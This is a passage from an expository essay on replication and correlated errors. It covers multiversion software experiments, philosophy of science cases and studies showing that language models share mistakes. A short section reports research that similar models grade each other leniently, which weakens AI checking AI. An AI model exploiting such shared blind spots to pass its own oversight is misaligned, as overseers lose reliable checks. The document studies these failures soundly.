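Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The probability that a program made by method A and one made by method B both fail is

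P(both fail) = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, each method had 10% of inputs on which it failed half the time. The result depends on how far those hard inputs overlap:

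| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 7.2 times as high |
| Half | 1.3% | 3.8 times as high |
| One in ten | 0.35% | The same |
| None | 0.11% | About a third as high |

Bishop reports a pair of programs that were never wrong at the same time, because one program's fault could only turn an output into a 1 and the other's could only turn it into a 0. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project, and conclude that engineers must measure dependence between programs.

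Using two different methods is not always better than using the same method twice. If method B failed on a random half of all inputs, its failures would be independent of method A's, but the two would still fail together 2.95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for using method A twice. Mixing methods helps most clearly when they are about equally reliable and the system works as long as one program is right. For majority votes among three programs, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule, and mixing methods can make the vote less reliable.

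The models also describe programs at a single point in time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers how they change as teams debug them. Debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs less diverse.

Methods that look different can still tend to fail on the same inputs. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs of language models built from different pre-trained model families shared errors about as much as pairs from the same family.

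In the physics example, two tests through new channels raised the probability of a real violation from 2% to 87%. That calculation assumed that the fault could not affect either channel. If the fault still produced a positive result half the time in each channel, perhaps because all the laboratories used the same analysis code, the two results would raise the probability to only 6%.

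## What philosophers of science say replication proves

Anyone calculating how much a replication should raise confidence must first judge how likely a shared fault is and which methods it could affect. Philosophers of science disagree about how far a general rule can replace that judgement.

### Norton's four cases

Norton (2015) argues in *Replicability of Experiment* that no general rule determines what a replication shows about a result. The obvious candidate is that a successful replication is a good sign that the result is genuine, and a failed one is a good sign that it is spurious. Norton describes two cases in which scientists followed this rule and two in which they set it aside.

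In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach inflammation and ulcers to a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. *The Lancet* wanted to publish the full paper in 1984 but could not find a reviewer who believed it. Then a scientist named Skirrow had the work repeated in his own laboratory, got similar results, and told the journal, which published the paper unaltered. By 1987 groups around the world had confirmed the finding.

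In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A panel advising the US government counted five experiments that found excess heat and thirteen that did not, although people often say that the claim was rejected because nobody could replicate it. That count was hardly enough to dismiss an effect of such potential value. The panel's stronger reasons came from nuclear physics. Fusion on that scale should have released about a billion times more neutrons than Fleischmann and Pons reported. The palladium electrode also kept deuterium atoms at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far apart as they are in deuterium gas. Supporters of cold fusion cited hundreds of successful replications and concluded that nuclear theory was wrong.

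Physicists disregarded Dayton Miller's failed replication of the Michelson-Morley experiment. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the wind that the Earth's motion should cause if light travelled through a medium called the ether. They found none, as Einstein's theory of relativity would later require. In 1925 Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California and measured a wind of 10 kilometres per second. He was president of the American Physical Society and had worked with Morley, so nobody could dismiss him as a crank. Einstein privately blamed temperature differences, since a difference of a tenth of a degree in the air along the light's path would have been enough to produce the result. The physicist Hans Thirring noticed that Miller's wind pointed north-west in about 95% of the observations, although the compass direction of a wind fixed in space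 should have changed through the day as the Earth turned. Robert Shankland and his colleagues did not re-analyse the data until 1955, when they found that the positive results were correlated with temperature variations.

Norton's last case is a set of trials in which people prayed for hospital patients. Trials in 1988 and 1999 both reported that the patients recovered better. Many scientists and theologians gave these results no weight because they saw no reason why divine help should show up in recovery statistics. Leonard Leibovici made a similar point with a spoof in 2001. In 2000, he had arranged prayers for randomly chosen patients who had been treated between 1990 and 1996, and their records showed shorter fevers and hospital stays. The case is a weak example of successful replication, since one review found that only the 1988 and 1999 trials, out of five, were positive.

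Norton explains all four cases by background facts. To infer an effect from a result, scientists need reason to think both that the effect could produce such a result and that nothing else did. Replication helps only with the second condition, and only against errors that change when someone else repeats the work. Replication showed that the bacteria were not a contaminant in one laboratory. But sceptics about prayer thought that the first condition had failed, and more trials could not fix that. Leibovici argued that if a claim is unlikely enough to begin with, a trial will hardly change its probability. The Bayesian ceiling on repeated results has the same cause.

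Belew (2025), in *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, accepts that replication is not a rule of logic but thinks Norton underrates it, because scientists learn which background facts to trust partly by seeing which results keep recurring. For example, doctors in Britain and elsewhere in Europe began prescribing the diabetes drug metformin in 1958 and kept doing so because it reliably lowered blood sugar, although its precise molecular target is still unknown. Belew adds that Einstein's remark about temperature was only a guess until Shankland's group confirmed it. Belew counts that work as a replication, though Norton describes it as a re-analysis of Miller's data.

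Metformin is not a counterexample to Norton's view, which requires only some possibility that a treatment works, not a known mechanism. Norton and Belew differ more clearly over homeopathy. Norton would not accept any trial as proof that a remedy with no active ingredient works. Belew would take a benefit beyond placebo seriously if rigorous trials kept finding one, though so far they have not. Belew's policy leaves more room for discoveries that contradict accepted theory, such as superconductivity at 35 kelvin, but it is riskier if the trials share a fault.

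### What was replicated?

Researchers can also repeat a result without knowing what caused it. Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, uses the Mozart effect as an example. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported that people did better on a test of spatial reasoning after hearing a Mozart sonata. Others failed to find the effect with different tests, and Rauscher conceded that it was limited to the kind of reasoning her test measured. Critics also suggested that the sonata had worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood, not because it was by Mozart.

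Repeating the original experiment might show that the sonata raises scores, but could not show whether the composer, the key or the tempo is responsible. Feest treats a mistake about which one is responsible as a systematic error, and argues that direct replication cannot detect it. She doesn't think conceptual replication solves the problem either. A researcher who switches to another piece by Mozart assumes that both pieces work for the same reason, which is what the experiments were meant to test. She concludes that replication matters less than psychologists think, and that they should test for specific errors instead.

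Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, wants to drop the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. An experiment can sample stimuli, measures and settings as well as people. If researchers mean their conclusion to cover a whole population of any of these, repeating the experiment with a new sample from that population is a replication, whether the sample is of people or pieces of music. If they mean it to cover only a particular drug, for example, a study that uses a different drug is an extension. For Machery, replications test whether an experiment reliably gives the same result, and extensions test whether the result supports the researchers' conclusion.

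A 2021 reply to both philosophers defended replication and the older distinction. It argued that changing the method does not beg the question, because the second experiment can fail. If researchers predict that two experiments will show the same effect and the results differ, they learn that they had misunderstood the effect. Researchers also can't track down a systematic error unless their results are stable enough to reappear while they vary one thing at a time.

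The first argument works well when experiments disagree, but Feest's worry remains when they agree. A second upbeat piece by Mozart would raise scores whether the composer or the mood caused the effect. Testing a gloomy piece by Mozart and an upbeat one by someone else would separate the two explanations, but only a researcher who had already thought of mood would choose those pieces.

### Precision, accuracy and the Hubble constant

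Matarese and McCoy, in *When “Replicability” is More than Just “Reliability”*, keep both kinds of replication and give each its own job. Direct replication tests precision, meaning how much random error a result contains. Conceptual replication tests accuracy, meaning how much systematic error it contains. They illustrate this with the Hubble constant, H<sub>0</sub>, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. A galaxy at distance D recedes at speed

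v = H<sub>0</sub> × D

Astronomers give H<sub>0</sub> in kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years). They can infer it from the cosmic microwave background, using the standard model of cosmology, or measure it directly from the speeds and distances of galaxies. The distances come from a "ladder" of methods. The apparent shift of nearby stars as the Earth orbits the Sun gives the shortest distances. Astronomers use these to calibrate stars of known brightness in nearby galaxies, and use those stars to calibrate type Ia supernovae, which are exploding stars much farther away.

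| Programme | Method | H<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Planck | Microwave background and the standard model | 67.4 |
| SH0ES | Ladder with pulsating stars called Cepheids as the middle step | 73.2 |
| Carnegie-Chicago | Ladder with red giants at their peak brightness as the middle step | Between 69 and 70 |

By 2021 the Planck and SH0ES values for the Hubble constant were 4.2 standard deviations apart. If the Planck value is right, the SH0ES distances are about 8% too short. That could happen if the reference stars gave off 18% more light than astronomers thought, because apparent brightness falls with the square of distance.

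In the 2000s the two methods agreed, but only because both were imprecise. Each programme then repeated and refined its measurements, largely by the same method, and the ranges stopped overlapping. Matarese and McCoy count these repeats as direct replications. The repeats could not show whether the problem was in the measurements or in the standard model, but they made the measurements precise enough to reveal it.

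The Carnegie-Chicago team kept most of the SH0ES ladder but replaced the Cepheids. If its result had matched Planck's, astronomers would have suspected the Cepheids. If it had matched the SH0ES result, they would have looked for an error elsewhere, for example in the supernovae. The result fell between the two, which was less helpful. Matarese and McCoy conclude from this design that neither similar nor dissimilar methods always make the better test, because agreement counts for more when the methods have little in common, but disagreement is easier to trace when they share a lot.

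They also use the case to argue against Machery. If astronomers treated every measurement of H<sub>0</sub> as another sample from one population, they could pool four decades of results into a single peak and see no problem. Machery could answer that he would call measurements by different methods extensions and not pool them, which makes much of the dispute look verbal. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, found that his account of the purpose of replication was much the same as earlier ones, and Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, called it a misleading "semantic shift". A later commentary defended Machery, so philosophers have not settled on a terminology. But both sides agree that testing for random error and testing for systematic error are different tasks.

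A single study can do some of both, as the Keck Array did for BICEP2. The disagreement over the Hubble constant was still unresolved in 2025, after the James Webb Space Telescope had observed both kinds of reference star.

### When varied evidence confirms less

Matarese and McCoy's argument for conceptual replication relies on the variety-of-evidence thesis, the thesis that, other things being equal, agreement between different kinds of evidence confirms a claim more than agreement between similar kinds. The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple argument for it. If three methods each have a 20% chance of misleading us, and they fail independently, all three will mislead us only 0.8% of the time.

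Wimsatt also warned of pseudorobustness, in which methods seem independent but are not. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) gives mesosomes as an example. Philip Fitz-James had used several fixatives and both light and electron microscopes, and he thought a special stain showed mesosomes in living bacteria. He argued that so much varied evidence meant they were real.

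The thesis can fail even when the instruments are fully independent. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that a hypothesis can receive more support from one instrument used repeatedly than from several. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Each instrument has only a 20% chance of working, and a working instrument is always right. A broken one gives a positive result at random 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. A second raises it to 84% if it comes from another instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. A broken instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument works.

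The result depends on broken instruments being erratic. Claveau assumed instead that an unreliable source is biased and always errs in the same direction. In the example, that would mean that 20% of broken instruments are stuck on positive and the rest on negative:

| Two positive results from | Broken instruments answer at random | Broken instruments are stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The same instrument | 88% | 69% |
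| Two separate instruments | 84% | 84% |

With a stuck instrument, the second reading adds nothing and variety wins again. This is the more relevant case for reproducible artifacts.

Even so, more varied evidence does not always provide stronger confirmation. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, object that both earlier models treat an unreliable instrument as completely uninformative, and propose a different model of reliability. No single theorem covers every kind of error, so anyone applying these results has to know roughly how the instruments go wrong.

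### Two meanings of independence

Stegenga and Menon distinguish two things that scientists might mean by independent evidence. Evidence is ontically independent if it comes from different materials, theories or apparatus. It is conditionally independent if, once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, one result doesn't make the other more or less likely:

P(E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> | H) = P(E<sub>1</sub> | H) × P(E<sub>2</sub> | H)

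and likewise if H is false. This is close to error independence.

Many arguments from varied evidence establish only the first kind of independence and assume that the second follows, which it may not. Suppose a disease causes each of two symptoms in half of its patients, independently, and doctors detect the symptoms with two perfect tests that have no chemistry in common. Among people without the disease, 30% have another illness that always causes both symptoms. If the disease starts out with a probability of 50%, one positive test raises it to 62.5%, but two positive tests lower it to 45%, because both symptoms occur in only 25% of people with the disease and in 30% of people without it.

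Two methods can share assumptions as long as they don't share doubtful ones. Two microscopes may both depend on the wave theory of light, for example, and Stegenga and Menon see no harm in this because the theory is so well established.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks probabilistic independence is the wrong test. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water and wondered whether the cause was something alive. He then tried powdered minerals, and they jiggled too. The two experiments had almost everything in common, and a flaw in how Brown suspended the particles would have affected both. The second was still valuable because it ruled out life as the cause.

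On Schupbach's account, a new test adds useful variety if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests had not ruled out. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, he credits the philosopher Paul Horwich with inspiring the idea. The number of differences between two studies is therefore a poor guide to useful variety. For example, none of the Keck Array's new parts could rule out dust.

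### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more basic difficulty. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether there were waves to find before they could tell whether a detector was good, and they needed a good detector to know whether there were waves. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Believers in N-rays reasoned in the same circle when they took failure to see the rays as a sign of poor eyesight.

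The standard reply is that scientists can check an instrument without settling the disputed question. They can feed it a signal of known size, as physicists did with gravitational-wave detectors, or see whether a different kind of instrument gives the same result. Collins objected that calibration assumes the test signal resembles the real one. This is fair, but scientists can often test that assumption separately, and Wood avoided the circularity at Nancy by removing the prism. Comparing different instruments is more open to objection, because it works only if they do not share an error.

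### Judging independence without knowing the errors

These philosophers largely agree that repeating an experiment with the same method cannot remove an error built into that method. They also agree that no one can tell from the results alone how much a replication proves. They disagree about whether anyone can judge two methods to be independent without already knowing how each is likely to go wrong.

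Matarese and McCoy are the most optimistic. They recommend very different methods because these can expose errors that nobody has thought of. Schupbach requires researchers to list rival explanations before they can say whether a new test adds anything. Stegenga and Menon require them to know which shared assumptions are doubtful, and Norton and Feest want them to examine each case for its particular errors. Harris (2021) goes further in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, arguing that theoretical models cannot have the probabilistic independence that one prominent defence of trusting their agreement requires.

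The optimists are right that disagreement can reveal a problem. The disagreement between Planck and SH0ES revealed one that nobody had predicted or could locate. Agreement is harder to interpret because measurements can agree on a wrong value, as they did for the electron's charge in 1928. Matarese and McCoy themselves say that if Planck and SH0ES had continued to agree, astronomers would still have needed a convincing argument that they had identified every relevant source of error.

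## Experiments on separately written programs and on language models

In computing, researchers can sometimes measure how independent two sources are instead of relying on judgment. They give many programs or AI models the same problems, compare the outputs with known answers, and count how often several get the same problem wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1980s some engineers wanted to test safety-critical software by having two teams each write a version and running both on many inputs. They would accept matching outputs as correct, which would save the work of finding the right answers separately. Two early experiments had graded programs this way, so neither could have revealed a mistake that both versions contained.

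*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. The program took in a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

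Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a single set might have removed the same mistake from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked their results against those of a 28th, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed the run if it got any of them wrong.

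Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. To work out how often independent programs would fail together, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate, p<sub>i</sub>. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P<sub>0</sub> = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>27</sub>)

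If P<sub>1</sub> is the chance that exactly one program fails, then two or more should fail together on

n(1 − P<sub>0</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>)

of n inputs. For this experiment the formula gives about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The actual count was 1,255, ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed together.

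Programs written at two universities 3,000 miles apart still shared faults. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault had occurred at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, so comparing cosines gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

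Four programs shared the cosine mistake, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with different mistakes often failed together. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written by the same two researchers a few years later, describes coincident failures caused by faults in quite separate parts of the programs. The faults were related through what the programs had to calculate for the input on which they failed, not through the faulty lines of code.

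Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant published a full analysis of the faults in 1990. According to the summary in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, accounted for most of the coincident failures. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts of the problem were hardest.

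### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped introduce multi-version programming in the 1970s, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the test. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

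Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. Counting identical faults could not show whether programs failed independently, since different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the critics had not tested their own programs for independence. The critics' specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

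The best evidence in the reply came from other researchers. A group led by NASA ran 921,000 inputs through 20 programs written at four universities by a method close to the critics' own. It also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group.

Mark Joseph, another critic, objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. If three programs vote and all give different wrong answers, the system produces no result, which he thought better than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no output has failed too. Joseph's objection is stronger for replication, where differing wrong answers are a useful warning. But it does not justify assuming independence here. Knight and Leveson reported the same outcome when the programs voted on each of the 241 results separately, and two programs that get the same true-or-false result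 wrong must give the same wrong answer.

The experiment was limited to student programmers, short programs and a single problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this problem, not that writing several versions was useless.

### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They kept the original specification, the 200 entrance tests and the million random inputs. They obtained 69 attempts from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of these passed the entrance tests.

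| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI programs were more reliable than the students' programs. They failed together 3.7 times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio does not show that the AI programs were more independent, because the ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. For example, the 17 programs written in Rust had 419 coincident failures, whereas five would be expected if their failures were independent.

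Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different agent systems or were written in different languages. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 had programs from different agent systems and 81 had programs in different languages.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle through all three instead. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A smaller group of failures arose because the specification did not make clear how to measure an angle. These failures may only reflect a different interpretation of the specification from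 the one used in the reference program.

Ron and colleagues then had the programs vote in threes. Across all 17,296 possible trios, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of trios never failed. The worst single program had failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but not those that two members shared.

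The geometry mistake was avoidable, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. All the models date from early 2026 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the models in a new pool might no longer make this mistake, though they might share others.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Two programs that both get a true-or-false question wrong must have given the same answer. Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test of shared errors, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers.

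*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. (This is not the Kim of the methane-storage experiment.) On Helm, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

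Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The figures show that the models' errors are not independent, but they do not show that the models copied each other or learned from the same data.

Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predicted when two models would agree on their errors. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if the same company had made both, and about 8 points more often if they had the same basic architecture. Sharing a developer added only 2 points on Helm, where accuracy mattered more. On both leaderboards, more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had made them. The oddest pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that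 both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a more careful measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right, so a plain count of agreements makes good models look alike. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

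CAPA = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is how often the two models agree, and C is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. To find A, Goel and colleagues take the probability that each model assigns to an option, multiply the two together, add up the products for all the options in a question, and average over the questions. If every question has k options, then

C = a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)(1 − a<sub>2</sub>) / (k − 1)

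where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right answer. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree with complete confidence.

Suppose two models agree on 75% of questions with four options. If each is right half the time, C is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 0.33, and CAPA is 0.63. If each is right 80% of the time, C is 0.65 and CAPA is 0.28. The same raw agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity when the models are less accurate.

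Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this rise, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is unknown.

Faults in the answer key may be part of the explanation. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faults in the key account for a larger share of the mistakes counted. In the jury study described earlier, for example, two of the six unanimous errors were not real shared errors.

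Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The marks rose with the similarity between the marker and the model it was marking, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One marker from the Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model right 67% of the time. An AI agent that checks another agent's report by reading it could be too lenient for the same reason.

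The models in both 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced.

### Fewer errors, but more of them shared

A high correlation between two models' errors does not mean that they often make the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the proportions of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

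F = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]

As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the second term is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation ρ is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead would reduce it to 6.8%.

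Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, reading the models' verdicts from their written answers and from their internal activity. To read the internal activity, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognize whether a model treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

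The formula also shows what may happen if models become more accurate while their errors grow more alike. The figures here are invented:

| | Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |
| Stronger models | 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |

The stronger pair makes far fewer shared errors, so its agreement is more trustworthy. But a second model catches 38% of the errors that remain, compared with 56% in the weaker pair. If operators relied more on replication as models improved, they would be relying on a check that had become less effective.

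### Panels of many models

A larger panel of models should in principle be more reliable than two models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each pair.

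The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes by the effective-number formula. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

Unanimous verdicts are the closest parallel to a finding that every replicator confirms. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Kohli found that differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The models shared a tendency to see contradictions where people did not. Some of the sentences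 were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not share. The panel also included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied a newer and much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest public models in June 2026. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The share that every model failed was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without answer options.

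In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that choosing models from different developers made their errors slightly less correlated. On a mixture of subjects, the correlation was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.46 for models in different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Pairwise correlations also gave a poor idea of how often the whole pool would fail. From those correlations, Chen predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the true figure. The reason is that different patterns of joint failure can have the same pairwise correlations. Imagine three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two:

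- If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight.
- If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on one question in four.
- If the third is wrong exactly when one of the first two is right and the other wrong, all three are never wrong together.

An effective number calculated from average correlation would be three in every case, so finding out how often a whole group of replicators will fail together requires measuring that directly.

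Chen's figures do not show how often the models would have confirmed a false result, because all 67 models can fail a mathematics problem by giving different wrong answers, and that disagreement would be a warning. The 5.2% is also based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

### One model run many times

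The easiest way to replicate a language model's answer is to run the same model again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined which errors persist across repeated runs. They asked each question 15 times with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and once without. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

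As models grew larger, they made far fewer errors that varied from one run to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Rerunning a larger model therefore exposes a smaller share of its errors.

Many methods for detecting errors treat variation between runs as a warning sign. Researchers can score such a method by how often it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For a small Llama model answering science questions, a method based on variation scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on self-consistent ones.

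A different model was more helpful for detecting self-consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a mid-sized Qwen model made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added information from a second model's internal activity to their best detector, its score for the small Llama model's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

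Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is compatible with Kim and colleagues' 60% because the two figures measure different things. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started from all the questions on which one model was consistently wrong, including the many that the other got right. The chance that a replicator repeats an error is the chance that it is also wrong, multiplied by the chance that it then gives the same wrong answer. The 60% is an estimate of only the second factor. The 9.6% also depends on Llama being the larger model and on a strict definition of repetition. Newer models have replaced all of those tested.

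### Many reports from one source

AI agents usually work from evidence, such as a document or a dataset, as well as what they learned in training. Bara tested how errors in the evidence combine with errors in reading it, using more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one division, the revenue of a second as a percentage of the first, and the growth of a third since the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, which the memo did not state. The memos were inaccurate by a random amount, so an estimate could be wrong because of the memo, the model or both.

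Bara then combined several estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained the true figure in 94.0% of 300 cases with one report per company, but in only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. The range had become much narrower, while the average estimate's typical error had fallen only from 96 to 87, for companies with an average revenue of about 500.

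The inaccurate memo was part of the problem, but allowing for it was not enough, because the model also tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Bara used a separate set of companies to estimate the correlation between these reading errors at about 0.72. When the calculation allowed for both kinds of shared error, the range contained the true revenue between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time, however many reports it combined.

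Bara also gave the model 16 separate memos about each company, and the memos had independent inaccuracies. Treating the reports as independent now worked well, and the range contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time. Using one model therefore did not always make the reports dependent, because its reading errors mostly coincided when it read the same memo but not different ones. Separate documents would help less on a task where a model has a strong bias in one direction.

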